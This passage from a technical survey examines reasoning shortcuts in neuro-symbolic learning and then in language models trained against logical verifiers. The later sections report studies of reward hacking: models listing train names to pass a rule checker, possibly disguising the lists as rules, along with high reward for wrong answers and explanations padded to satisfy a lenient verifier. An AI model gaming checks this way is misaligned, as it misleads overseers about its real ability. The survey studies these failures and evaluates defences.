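Abduction is reasoning from an observation to an explanation of it. In abductive learning, a program lists the sets of concepts that would explain the known answer, chooses one and trains the network on it as if it were a label. Suppose two digits from 0 to 4 add up to 5, and the network reads them as 3 and 3. The candidates are 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 4 and 1. A program that prefers the fewest changes to the network's reading chooses 2 and 3 or 3 and 2.

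The same preference can entrench a shortcut. If the network reads a 2 and a 3 as 4 and 1, the total is already correct, so the program confirms the reading. In a 2024 analysis of abductive learning, Yang and colleagues proved that the shortcut risk is lower than for other approaches when the distance between any reading and any candidate is zero. The current reading then has no advantage over the other explanations, but the program is still not guaranteed to choose the true one.

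Marconato and colleagues compare remedies and list abductive learning as successful on digit sums, unsuccessful on driving and untested on the logic tasks. The digit-sum rating is weak evidence, because they also list reconstruction as successful on digit sums, although reconstruction scored at most 0.1 on even-odd sums.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use a few labelled images as fixed reference points. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers called its embedding. A concept's prototype is the average embedding of its labelled examples, and the concept's probability for a new image falls as the squared distance between the image's embedding and the prototype grows. If there are only two candidate concepts, with prototypes at squared distances of 1 and 4, the nearer one gets a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or about 95%.

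They prove that the rule then moves an embedding mainly towards prototypes it is already close to, but they overstate the contrast with ordinary networks. The scaling comes from softmax, which has the same effect in an ordinary classifier, as the calculation for the unlabelled 6 showed. Prototypes do add a geometry in which resemblance to a labelled image directly determines the concept.

The researchers labelled one image per concept for the digit task and Kand-Logic, an rsbench task about patterns of coloured shapes. For the driving task, they labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. They also trained ordinary networks on the same labels before introducing the rules, and for the digit and shape tasks they added more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. The table gives concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog, in per cent.

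| Task | No concept labels | Pretrained on the labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd sums | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Kand-Logic | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Driving | 8 | 5 | 16 |

On digits, ten labelled images help far more when used for prototypes than for pretraining, and semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks gain just as much from prototypes. On Kand-Logic, pretraining does nearly as well as prototypes, so most of the benefit there comes from having labels at all. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute this to how uniform the shapes are.

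The driving result is poor. Collapse fell from 82% to 35%, so the network used many more concepts, but the score rose only from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of 15, which means that it usually used them wrongly. The starting score of 8 is far below the 39.4 that Marconato and colleagues reported for DeepProbLog, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster and that every concept has a labelled example. If a concept has no example, Andolfi and Giunchiglia start its prototype at a random point near the average of the known prototypes. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 with one concept unlabelled and to 42 with two. A user therefore has to know in advance which concepts occur and find an example of each.

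### Adding sums until one mapping remains

Another option is to add rules or training examples until they exclude every shortcut. Takemura and colleagues automate this with a logic solver. The solver searches for an unintended mapping that fits the rules and examples, the program adds a constraint that excludes it, and the search repeats. If k unintended mappings fit at the start, the procedure needs at most k rounds. The resulting set of additions is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

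*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) calls the number of unintended mappings the shortcut multiplicity. It is 2 for the four sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and adding 0 + 2 = 2 reduces it to 0. In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue tested whether networks learn the intended digits when the unintended mappings are ruled out. Case 1 has the four sums, and Case 2 adds 0 + 2. Case 3 adds 0 + 3 to Case 2, Case 4 adds 0 + 4 to Case 2, and Case 5 adds both. The table gives digit accuracy in per cent for images of 0 to 4, averaged over ten runs.

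| System | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 21.1 | 26.2 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 30.4 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP, pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, arithmetic rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
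| Matrix encoding | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |

The 41.1% score in Case 1 is what a reasoning shortcut should produce. Both shortcuts classify 0 and 1 correctly but misclassify 2, 3 and 4, and zeros and ones make up 41.2% of these test images. NeurASP and the matrix encoding evidently learned shortcuts in Case 1 and avoided them as the sums increased.

From Case 2 onwards only the intended mapping fits, so the later failures must come from optimisation or from how the researchers set up each system, not from ambiguity. For example, the two versions of NeurASP differ by 56 points in Case 2. One program lists the valid pairs of digits and the other states the rule of addition. The matrix encoding also needs 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, although both are logically redundant. These sums probably help because the network already recognises 0, so each one works almost like a label for the other digit.

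Logic Tensor Networks stay at 19.1%, which is exactly the share of zeros in the test images and so the score of a network that always answers "0". Any definite mapping that satisfies the four sums reads 0 and 1 correctly and so scores at least 41%. The networks therefore did not satisfy the rules with a shortcut, and more likely failed to fit them at all. Takemura and Inoue, however, describe both Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss as satisfying the constraints with wrong concepts.

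DeepProbLog's 0.2% is harder to believe, because random guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, and a network that fits only 0 + 0 = 0 would already recognise the zeros. In the printed programs, DeepProbLog and semantic loss also compute the same quantity for this task, the total probability of the valid pairs, yet they score 0.2% and 19.1% respectively. Semantic loss reached 42.9% on the same four sums in the diffusion-model experiments of van Krieken and colleagues.

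In Takemura and Inoue's experiments, DeepProbLog can learn digits. It scored 89.5% after training on 25,600 examples of sums modulo 9, where only the remainder after division by 9 counts. Remainders cannot separate 0 from 9, and 89.5% is close to the best score one can expect from a network that reads those two digits alike. A fault in the set-up of the four-sum test, such as a mismatch between the numbering of outputs in training and testing, would explain the 0.2% score better than a reasoning shortcut does. DeepStochLog's scores of at most 1% may also come from such a fault.

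The comparison may also favour the matrix encoding. Its printed rules list only the intended pair for each total, such as 2 and 3 for the total 5, which would reveal the digits. Takemura and Inoue call these rules illustrative. The score of 41.1% in Case 1 suggests that the actual encoding allowed other pairs, since the printed rules would have excluded both shortcuts. The experiment shows that additional sums can remove a shortcut in practice, but it is poor evidence for ranking the systems.

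### Reporting doubt about concepts

If no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a network's predictions can at least show which concepts are uncertain. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues introduced BEARS in 2024, a method that trains several concept readers and averages their predictions. One term in its loss pushes the readers towards different mappings, and another spreads their predictions over more concepts. The usual number of readers is 5 to 10, according to the 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues.

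Suppose three readers each learn a different one of the three mappings that fit the four sums. All of them read 0 and 1 correctly, so the average gives the correct values of these digits a probability of 1. They read a 2 as 2, 3 and 4 respectively, so the average gives each of these values a probability of one third. For a 2 and a 3 together, they predict the pairs 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 4 and 1. All three pairs add up to 5, so the average still gives this sum a probability of 1, although the digits are uncertain. This works only if BEARS averages the predictions for whole pairs. If it averaged each digit separately and then combined the results, the total 5 would have a probability of only one third.

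In the driving comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, an ensemble more than halved the calibration error of a single model. The ensemble's confidence better reflects how often it is wrong, but the errors remain. BEARS does not make the network read a 2 correctly, and its uncertainty estimates are only as good as the diversity of the networks in its ensemble. If they all learn the same shortcut, their averaged prediction is as confident as that of any one of them.

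Knowing which concepts are uncertain reduces the number of labels needed. In the four-sum example, the uncertain concepts are 2, 3 and 4, and labelling 2 is enough to determine the other two. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing labels this way works better than using the uncertainty of a single network, which is often confident about its wrong concepts.

### When the rules are learned too

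All these remedies assume that someone has supplied correct rules. A system that learns its rules from data together with the concepts can also satisfy them by making the rules themselves empty, which does not happen in vacuous satisfaction. Suppose it looks for a rule of the form w₁P + w₂Q ≥ b, where P and Q are 1 if true and 0 if false. If w₁, w₂ and b are all zero, the rule holds for every input and the network learns nothing from it.

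In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, Li, Huang and colleagues addressed this problem with a trust region, which keeps the numbers in a learned rule close to their starting values. If the starting values are further from zero than the trust region allows them to move, the rule cannot become empty. It can still be wrong, because the trust region keeps it near its starting values even if those are far from correct.

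A non-empty rule can also compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to such joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the learned concepts and rules differ from the intended ones but together give the right answers. Suppose the system learns a table of totals for the four sums instead of using addition. It could read 2 as 0, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and then learn that "0 + 2" is 5 and "0 + 3" is 6. With such a table, a mapping fits as long as the four training pairs receive four different readings. Of the 3,125 ways to read five digits as five digits, 1,720 meet this condition, compared with three under the rules of addition.

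Some of these errors can be corrected. In 120 of the 1,720 mappings, including the intended one, every digit has its own reading, so someone can compare the readings with a few labelled images, then rename the concepts and adjust the table. The other 1,600 give at least two digits the same reading, and renaming cannot separate them. Even a model that read every digit correctly might not learn the right rules, because the four sums determine only four of the 25 entries in the table.

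Bortolotti and colleagues derived conditions under which training recovers both concepts and rules up to such a renaming. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. Marconato and colleagues had already expected systems that learn their rules to be vulnerable to shortcuts. The safeguards are therefore weakest when the designer knows little about the rules and the system has to learn them.

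The table lists what each remedy costs and which failure it addresses.

| Remedy | Cost | Failure addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reading | input that splits into objects | confusion between the concepts of different objects |
| Labels for some concepts | annotation, possibly of many combinations | any shortcut that misreads a labelled concept |
| Several tasks | answers for each additional task | shortcuts that fit one task but not the others |
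| More sums or rules | new examples or an expert, and a check for remaining mappings | shortcuts that the additions contradict |
| Reconstruction | a decoder and images simple enough to redraw | merged concepts |
| Entropy term | little computation, but one more weight to set | use of too few concepts |
| Abductive learning | a search for explanations and a suitable distance | early commitment to one explanation, without a guarantee |
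| Prototypes | at least one labelled example per concept | readings that conflict with labelled examples |
| BEARS | training 5 to 10 concept readers | unjustified confidence in wrong concepts |
| Trust region for learned rules | a limit on how far rules can move from their start | empty rules |

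## Language models trained against logical checkers

All the losses described so far measure how a small change in the network's probabilities would affect a rule. Language models often learn from logical rules without this information. The model writes a complete answer, and a program called the verifier checks it and returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. No gradient passes through the verifier, so training samples answers and makes those with higher rewards more probable. Developers widely use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to improve reasoning in mathematics and code.

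Semantic loss adds up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments, including ones the network has never predicted, whereas a verifier can reward only answers the model writes. If a problem is so hard that the model never finds the intended rule but sometimes writes a shortcut that passes, the verifier rewards only the shortcut.

Even when the model writes both a correct answer and a wrong one that passes the checker, both receive the same reward. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 and the wrong one has 0.2, training reinforces the wrong one twice as strongly. For a single problem, the expected reward is the total probability S of the accepted answers. Maximising S by gradient ascent moves the model in the same direction as minimising the loss −log S by gradient descent, so the winner-take-all theorem applies here too.

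Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use the term accepted error for an answer that passes the verifier but fails the intended task. When the task is to find a rule, the equivalent of shortcut satisfaction is an answer that passes without containing the rule. This requires only that the verifier leave something unchecked, whereas vacuous satisfaction requires a false condition.

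### Listing cases instead of stating a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied such answers with SLR-Bench, a collection of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must give a minimal rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" is a valid answer, while the shortcut "train0 is eastbound" only repeats a label.

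An ordinary verifier accepts both. It applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every eastbound train is classified as eastbound and no westbound train is. Comparing the answer with a reference solution would be unreliable, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

Helff and colleagues gave each of 14 models 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, and collected one answer per puzzle. They ran one of the models, GPT-5 mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often each model found a valid rule in the hardest tier and how many shortcuts it gave in each tier.

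| Model | Valid rules, hard tier | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
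| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0–14% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are systematic in models trained with RLVR and absent in others. They counted no shortcuts in models without RLVR, although they had to presume which OpenAI models had been trained with it. But "systematic" is too strong for the RLVR-trained models. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts, GPT-5 produced only four, and both OLMo-3 models produced none despite their RLVR training. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts do not describe current systems.

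When shortcuts are common, the ordinary check is useless as a measure of ability. In the hard tier, GPT-5 nano would pass this check on about 77% of the puzzles, GPT-5 mini at high effort on 68%, and GPT-5 on 50%, but ranking the three by valid rules reverses the order.

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the two harder tiers. Helff and colleagues interpret them as a fallback the model uses when it can't find a puzzle's rule. One would expect this behavior if training had rewarded any answer that passes the checker.

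Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini gave none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high (the text of the paper gives 84). The extra computation also helped it find valid rules, but among the hard puzzles it failed to solve, the share with a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to about 9% at medium and 42% at high.

OLMo-3.1 had the same training as OLMo-3 but with a longer RLVR stage, and it gave 13 shortcut answers in a thousand, while OLMo-3 32B gave none. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that further training reinforces shortcuts. The evidence is weak because the count is small and comes from a single pair of models.

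Some shortcuts were written as rules but named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. However, the puzzles ask for a rule, so a model might write its list as one only to match the requested format.

### Checking the answer on a renamed problem

Helff and colleagues detect these lists by testing each answer on a second version of the puzzle that changes only the names of the trains and cars, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but the colors red and blue stay the same.

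| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" | passes | passes, because t1 has a red car |
| "train0 is eastbound" | passes | fails, because nothing makes t1 eastbound |

The model answers only once, and the test needs no access to its parameters or reasoning, so it also works on commercial models.

The same check can provide the reward during training. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the verifier that uses renamed puzzles. They scored both copies with both verifiers, with a maximum reward of 10. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the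 other copy, the gap stayed near zero.

Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that a weak check can cause the shortcut and a better check can prevent it. However, the evidence comes from one run per verifier, one model size and one family of puzzles, and it does not show how GPT-5 nano acquired the same habit. A gap near zero means only that the model gained nothing from using names, not that it solved more puzzles.

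An answer that mentions no names gets the same result on both versions, so renaming cannot detect two other kinds of shortcut:

- **A list of descriptions.** An answer can describe each eastbound train by its cars instead of naming it. If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, the answer passes both checks without stating a general rule.
- **A coincidence.** "Eastbound if it has a car that is not blue" also fits the two trains in the example, but a train with only a green car would separate it from the rule about red cars.

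Renaming the colours as well wouldn't help, because the right rule would then fail too. Testing the answer on new trains labelled by the intended rule could expose both shortcuts, and limiting its length would discourage long lists. The coincidence is the same problem as a reasoning shortcut, since the examples allow more than one solution.

### What the verifier's own record can reveal

Renaming the trains adds knowledge that the ordinary verifier lacks, namely that a correct rule cannot depend on the trains' names. Moya and colleagues prove that without some additional knowledge, nobody can reliably detect the errors a verifier accepts.

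The proof compares two situations with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so both situations produce the same answers, rewards and gradients with the same probabilities. An alarm based only on this record therefore goes off equally often in both. No adjustment to training based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. If an adjustment does so in one situation, it reduces correct answers without reducing accepted errors in another situation where the correct and incorrect answers are swapped.

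The theorem is a worst-case result, because it allows any accepted answer to be the correct one. Anyone who reads "train0 is eastbound" and knows what a rule is can tell that it isn't the correct answer. Lists can therefore still be detected, but not by collecting more verdicts from the same verifier.

Moya and colleagues also derive when accepted errors become a larger share of the accepted answers. In the simple example above, their share grows only if they are already more probable than the correct answers. In a real model, different answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour accepted errors even more. Moya and colleagues call this leakage, and it can make a minority of errors grow. In a small simulation, they varied the initial share of errors among accepted answers:

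- from 10%, correctness improved along with the reward;
- from 30%, correctness first improved and then declined while the reward kept rising;
- from 50%, correctness declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the researchers planted the hint, these figures show that a model can earn high reward with mostly wrong answers, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

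Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness. The method finds the change in parameters that would make the audited errors less probable, removes the part that would alter the acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the training step. This shifts probability from errors to correct answers. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter gave 95.2%. The formal guarantee requires audits that cover every error the model can produce, so it does not apply to the result with partial audits. The audits must also be accurate, which is easy to achieve for digit sequences but can be expensive elsewhere.

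### Verifiers that reward padding

A checker can also test a real logical property that is too easy to satisfy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with access policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

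A set of features is sufficient if, like an implicant, its values alone determine the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal sufficient set and score any explanation exactly. The F1 score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation includes). Explanations are also penalized for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

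Suppose three features determine a decision and the explanation cites these three and five others. Recall is 1, precision is 3/8, and F1 is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited set is sufficient gives this explanation the maximum score, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven flawed verifiers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps, tracking the exact score throughout. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The table shows the main results, with two values where they trained twice. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

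| Verifier | Selection error | Reward reported at the end | True score on new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Decision only, reasons ignored | 0.504 | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Random misreading, 5% per feature | 0.043 | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
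| Random misreading, 30% per feature | 0.308 | 0.46 | 0.641 |
| Some features treated as identical | 0.030 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |

Under the sufficiency and recall verifiers, the model cited more and more features, which raised its reward but lowered its true score. Under the verifier that ignored reasons, almost every answer stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the sampled answers earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

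Arunkumar and colleagues emphasise the danger of optimistic verifiers, which score explanations above their true value. They estimate that optimism does 2.3 times as much damage as pessimism for the same selection error, adjusted for how many steps had any effect. But the final scores in the table are no worse for optimistic verifiers than for noisy ones, since training with verifiers that misread 15% or 30% of the features also left the model below its starting point. The practical difference is that a noisy verifier gives low rewards, which signal a problem, while the sufficiency verifier gives near-perfect rewards as the explanations get worse.

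They repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. The model was less accurate than with exact training every time, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. However, the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of their proposed explanations accounts for the smaller losses. Checking selection error in advance therefore helps to find dangerous verifiers but not to predict how much harm they will do.

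An overall score can also hide the padding. On real public policies that the model had not seen, the padded explanations had the highest F1 of any version, 0.779, because their recall was 0.965. Their precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest. Reporting precision and recall separately reveals the padding, just as measuring satisfaction for each literal reveals vacuous satisfaction.

### Semantic loss for yes-or-no answers

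A language model can also learn from a rule through a gradient if its answers are simple enough. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, ask a model questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability of "yes" as the probability of the statement. Because each answer is a single word, they can apply semantic loss to rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal". For rules about longer texts, *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) proposes an approximation that evaluates the rule around a text sampled from the model.

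A model can satisfy every rule of this form by always answering "no", which makes every condition false, or by always answering "yes", which makes every conclusion true. Calanzone and colleagues recognise that a false condition satisfies the loss as readily as a true one, which can make answers less accurate. They therefore add known facts to the rule. If P is known to be true, the combined rule "P, and if P then Q" holds only when P and Q are both true, and the loss becomes −log(pq). This rules out always answering "no", but it amounts to labelling both statements. Always answering "yes" still satisfies the combined rule, so only known false statements and rules with negative conclusions, such as "an animal is not a virus", penalise it.

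The method produced large gains on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules about animals, plants and objects. The researchers trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and tested it on 85 others.

| Method | Facts (F1) | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| External solver corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
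| Ordinary loss on the known facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss on facts and rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |

About 90% of the known facts were false statements, so the ordinary loss taught the model to answer "false" to almost everything. The measure of rules kept counts only rules whose condition the model accepts, so vacuously satisfied rules don't raise it. The advantage of semantic loss depended on having few labels. When the researchers supplied 75% of a larger set of facts, which included conclusions, the ordinary loss scored 0.97 for facts and 0.98 for rules, while semantic loss scored 0.95 and 0.98.

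Later experiments with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, show the risk that a model will answer "yes" to everything. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained it on implications with known conditions, on a negation rule, or on both. The negation rule requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true. The table gives results on BeliefBank. In the table, "reversed" means that "if P, then Q" is rewritten as "if not Q, then not P".

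| Training | Facts (F1) | Implications kept | Reversed implications kept | Negations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary loss on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Implications | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications looks almost perfect except on negation, where it gave a statement and its negation the same answer in 99% of cases. Results on a second dataset, EntailmentBank, suggest that the model simply learned to answer "yes", although Calanzone and colleagues treat the failure as an ordinary trade-off between training objectives. Of the 2,635 statements in that test, the model answered "yes" to 2,557 and "no" to none, and gave invalid answers to the other 78. All the statements are true, so answering "yes" every time is always correct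 and never violates an implication. The model's consistency score of 0.98 on this dataset is therefore not evidence that it learned to reason.

The BeliefBank figures are harder to attribute to a model always answering "yes", which would reach an F1 of 0.98 for facts only if about 96% of the test statements were true. The evidence of real learning is clearer for Macaw-Large, which scored 0.79 on the facts that serve as conditions. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.18 on those facts if a tenth of them were true, as in training.

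Adding the negation rule made both uniform strategies fail and raised the share of negations kept from 0.01 to 0.82. But a model can satisfy the negation rule perfectly with every answer reversed, much as a digit reader can swap 0 and 1. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) also cautions that consistency does not guarantee truth. It enforces the same relation when a model answers rather than during training. On EntailmentBank, the model trained on both rules answered "no" to 486 of the true statements. When asked for "true" or "false" instead, it called 1,756 of them false, about as many as the untrained model did.
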